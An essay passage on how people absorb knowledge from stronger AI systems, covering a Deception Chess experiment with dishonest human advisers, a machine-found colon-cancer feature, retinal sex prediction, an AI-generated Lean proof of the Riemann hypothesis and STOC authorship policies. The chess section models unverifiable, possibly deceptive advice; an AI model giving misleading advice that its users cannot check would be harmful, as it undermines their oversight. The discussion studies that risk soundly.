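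Members of the online forum LessWrong have tried something similar in chess, partly to model people receiving AI advice that they can't check. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a player faced the chess engine Komodo 12 with the help of three human advisers. Zane was honest, and the other two were trying to make the player lose. Somebody else had assigned the roles at random, and the player didn't know who had which role.

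One of the dishonest advisers recalled suggesting a king move that the player and the other advisers thought was terrible. The adviser felt unable to back down, because an honest person wouldn't abandon a positional judgement without a specific refutation. By then, the player had almost no trust in this adviser. This suggests that a weaker player can sometimes identify bad advice by listening to stronger players argue about it.

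The result of a single game would be weak evidence about deception, partly because one game is such a small sample. The opponent in these games is also supposed to be stronger than the player, so the player might lose even without bad advice. A loss to a weaker opponent would be much better evidence that the dishonest advisers caused the loss.

Everyone thought the king move in this game looked terrible, and it was, but that clue would also be unreliable with a superhuman adviser. Strong players thought AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a mistake, and some of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles thought of its move and then chose another. A player who rejects whatever looks wrong to experts will avoid most bad advice from people, but will also reject many moves an engine could teach her.

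With an engine, she can test the advice better by playing the position out. If she takes the engine's side several times against an opponent of her own strength and keeps losing, the move is too hard for her for now. If she takes the other side against the engine and wins, the engine has probably misjudged the position.

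## Can doctors and mathematicians learn from AI in the same way?

Doctors can learn to recognise patterns that AI models have found in medical images, but so far they have learned only single features, nothing as broad as a chess engine's judgement. Mathematicians can now be certain that a theorem is true because an AI system has proved it, but in the most famous case they don't understand why the theorem is true.

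Chess players can check what an engine teaches them by playing a position out as often as they like. A doctor who learns a new warning sign for cancer may wait years to find out what happened to a patient who had it, and each patient gives only one result. Treatment can also make a genuine warning sign seem harmless, if doctors give chemotherapy to the patients who look worst and it works.

Medical AI is also superior in a much narrower way. A model may predict one thing from one kind of image better than doctors can, with no information about the patient's other illnesses. Some of that skill may come from a coincidence in the data. For example, if a hospital used an old scanner in the years when its treatments were worse, a model could learn to predict early death from the look of the old scanner's images.

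### A warning sign in colon cancer

Doctors usually estimate a colon cancer patient's chances of survival from how far the tumour has spread and how abnormal it looks under a microscope. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a neural network to predict survival directly from pictures of the tissue. They developed it using data from 3,652 patients with intermediate-stage cancer. The training data included how long each patient had survived, but not which parts of the pictures mattered.

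On new patients, the network had an AUC of about 0.70, which means that it gave a patient who died of the cancer within five years a higher risk than one who didn't about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was only slightly better than the standard clinical information alone, which scored about 0.68. But combining the two raised the score to 0.72–0.73, which suggests that the network used information missing from the standard clinical data.

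To find out what it was, the researchers built a surrogate, much as others have done for chess engines. They used a second network, trained on everyday photographs, to sort small patches of tumour into 200 groups that looked alike. The share of each tumour in each group explained 73–80% of the variation in the risk scores. Ten of the groups explained about 60%, compared with only 18% for the standard clinical features.

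One group, which showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, had by far the highest risk scores. The researchers named it the tumour adipose feature. The amount of it in a tumour predicted survival almost as well as the whole network did, with an AUC of 0.66 against 0.70 in one set of patients and 0.68 against 0.69 in another. Few chess surrogates come this close to the original engine with a single number, though the network is also far weaker at predicting survival than a chess engine is at playing chess.

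The patches in another of the ten groups were out of focus and mostly showed a less aggressive type of tumour, and the network gave them low risk scores. The tumour type is a good reason for a low score, but the blur is an artefact of preparing or scanning the slide. A pathologist who learned this group from examples might start treating blur as a sign of low risk.

### Teaching the feature to pathologists

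Two pathologists and three other researchers, all members of the team, then tried to learn the tumour adipose feature. After studying 50 examples, half typical and half chosen at random, they labelled 50 practice patches and saw the computer's answers. In the final test, on 200 new patches, the pathologists' labels matched the computer's on 87.0% and 90.5% of patches, and the other three researchers' on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. The feature is evidently easy to recognise, and experience in pathology gave no visible advantage.

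This test counted the computer's labels as correct, so it has the same weakness as grading a chess player with the engine she learned from. L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) used a better standard, patient survival, in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*.

Two pathologists in Italy, with 8 and 12 years of experience, studied the example patches and practised on some local cases to align their scoring. They then used ordinary microscopes, without AI, to examine slides from 258 patients, not knowing which patients had died. Each scored the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

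They gave the same score in 72% of cases, and agreed in 90% on whether the feature was widespread. It wasn't widespread in most tumours, so they would have agreed on that about two-thirds of the time by chance. Correcting for this gives an agreement, $\kappa$, of 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues compare this with values of 0.23–0.28 for the spread of tumour cells into small vessels, a sign that pathologists routinely look for.

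Within four years, 34 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). After allowing for the stage of the cancer, the researchers estimated that the widespread feature raised the risk of death at any given time by 87% (interval 23% to 185%). Smaller amounts of the feature made no difference. The estimate for deaths from the cancer itself was similar but much less certain, because only 36 of the 123 deaths were recorded as caused by it.

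In their main analysis, the researchers combined "several places" with "widespread" and found a smaller increase of 55%. They decided to look at the amounts separately after seeing pilot data from 200 cases. If those cases were among the 258, they tested the pattern partly on the data that had suggested it, and the 87% is probably too high.

Even so, this is better evidence of absorption than the grandmaster study in two respects. The pathologists used the feature unaided on whole cases from another country, and their judgements could be checked against patients' survival, which didn't depend on the machine. A pathologist who has learned the feature can also point to it on the slide, so she doesn't have to take a risk score on trust.

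The two pathologists learned to recognise only one of the features that go into predicting survival. Nobody tested whether they predicted survival better with it than with their usual methods, or whether it led to better treatment. Both had also co-written the study and practised together, so their agreement may overstate how well pathologists elsewhere would do.

### A feature that people had also found

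Pathologists in Germany noticed nearly the same feature at about the same time, without AI. They call it SARIFA, and their definition requires tumour cells to touch fat directly at the edge of the tumour, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) found that 117 of 175 published examples of the machine's feature met this definition, including all 25 of the most typical ones. None of 125 patches without the machine's feature met it.

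The human definition may be better. Among 138 cancers in which the tumour didn't touch fat, 45 still had the machine's feature because tumour cells lay close to the fat. Those patients didn't have significantly shorter survival than the others, though there was a slight trend in that direction and the group was small. The pathologists who learned from the machine may therefore have learned a rougher version of an idea that some of their colleagues could already define.

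Most of the later validation also concerns the human version. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled earlier studies. Patients whose tumours directly touched fat had a 77% higher risk of dying from the cancer (5,932 patients) and a 53% higher risk of dying from any cause (4,545 patients). All the studies looked back at old cases, so nobody yet knows whether using the sign improves doctors' decisions.

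The machine's own version has less support. Reitsam and colleagues found worse survival among patients with the machine's feature in 196 American cases. But they counted every tumour that touched fat as having the feature, and contact with fat could explain the whole result. They also wrote in 2024 that, as far as they knew, no tissue feature first discovered by deep learning had entered routine practice.

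### Telling men's eyes from women's

Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Eye doctors couldn't do this and had no reason to try, since they already know the patient's sex. But the task is a clean test of whether doctors can learn from AI, because they start with no skill at it and their answers can be checked immediately.

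In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a neural network to generate ideas, then checked them without it. An earlier version of the work, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), describes the tools. One highlights the parts of a photograph that affect the network's answer, and another produces images that show what the network responds to. The researchers used these tools to guess how men's and women's retinas might differ, and statistical tests supported five of the differences they proposed.

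They then trained 26 ophthalmologists to use the new features. Before training, the ophthalmologists performed at chance, no better than 31 people without medical expertise. After training, their average score had risen by 2.63 times the typical spread in scores (an effect size of 2.63).

Even such a large effect size doesn't imply high accuracy. Suppose a test has 100 photographs. People who guess will typically score within about 5 points of 50, so a gain of 2.63 times that spread would take them only to about 63%. Still, the improvement is hard to dismiss. Practice or a warm-up could explain some of the grandmasters' gains on AlphaZero's puzzles, but neither would help much on a task the doctors couldn't do at all.

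The experiment shows that the five differences are real and that doctors can learn to use them, but the network may rely on something else. Ipek Oruç, who led the research, therefore goes too far in VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) by saying that it "opens the black box of AI". What the network relies on hardly matters for teaching, and independent checking is a good protection against learning a network's mistakes.

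Doctors who learn from one collection of photographs may still do worse on another, as the networks do. A 2018 model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, but Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated this. The accuracy of the model in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) fell from 86.5% to 78.6% at a different hospital. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of only 0.80 in a more mixed group of patients.

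### Checking a proof and absorbing its idea

Mathematicians don't have to worry about noisy outcomes, because a computer can check a proof completely. But someone can check a proof without absorbing its idea, even when the theorem is very simple. The first few odd numbers always add up to a square, for example 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. To prove that this never fails, suppose that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. The next odd number is $2n+1$, and

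$$n^2 + (2n+1) = (n+1)^2$$

so the pattern continues. Anyone who knows some algebra can confirm this line without seeing why it works. The idea behind it is a picture. If you lay out $n^2$ coins in a square, you need $2n+1$ more to add a row, a column and the corner between them. Someone who has the picture can use it elsewhere. Adding a layer to three faces of a cube takes $3n^2+3n+1$ blocks, so 1 + 7 + 19 should be a cube, and it is 27.

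The same gap appeared on a very large scale in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library declared full confidence that the proof was correct.

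Nobody has read the whole proof. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 19 months. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". So mathematicians have mainly learned from this proof that the theorem holds. That is valuable because they can now rely on every result that depended on it. But their knowledge resembles that of a chess player who knows that an engine rates a position as winning but doesn't know why.

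The proof's length is a poor guide to how hard its ideas are. Alpöge said the written version was over 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that it was about 60,000. He suspects that most of it is unnecessary. Two weeks is too short to find out whether it contains a few learnable ideas.

Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof could be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. The comparison captures the shock of the proof better than the task of learning from it, because Go players could see which move they had to learn from, whereas number theorists still have to find the important steps among the proof's millions of lines.

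In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must give people insight and be something they can share and understand. By that definition, Alpöge and Claude haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis. It seems clearer to say that they have proved it but nobody has absorbed the proof yet. Otherwise the same text could become a proof years later, when somebody understood it.

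The mathematician Terence Tao wants his colleagues to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) compares mathematicians up to now with someone who is both telescope and astronomer. If AI becomes the telescope, mathematicians would still be the astronomers, and their work would be to digest the proofs that AI finds.

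Mathematicians could fully understand an AI system's proof and still miss some of its judgement. A proof, like a chess engine's main line, shows one route that works, but not the routes the system tried and abandoned or what made this one look promising. To absorb that judgement, mathematicians would have to get better at choosing approaches to new problems. Nobody seems to have tested whether studying AI proofs helps them do this.

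### Asking authors to explain themselves

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors for some evidence that they understand their papers. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission for 2027 must therefore include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, which are public and carry their names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

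The video should catch authors who can't explain their own paper at all, and making submissions public gives people a reason not to embarrass themselves. But an author can memorise a good explanation, possibly one an AI system wrote, just as a Go player can memorise an opening. A live question would be harder to prepare for. For example, a reviewer could remove one of the theorem's assumptions and ask where the proof breaks, much like moving a neighbouring stone and asking whether the shoulder hit still works.
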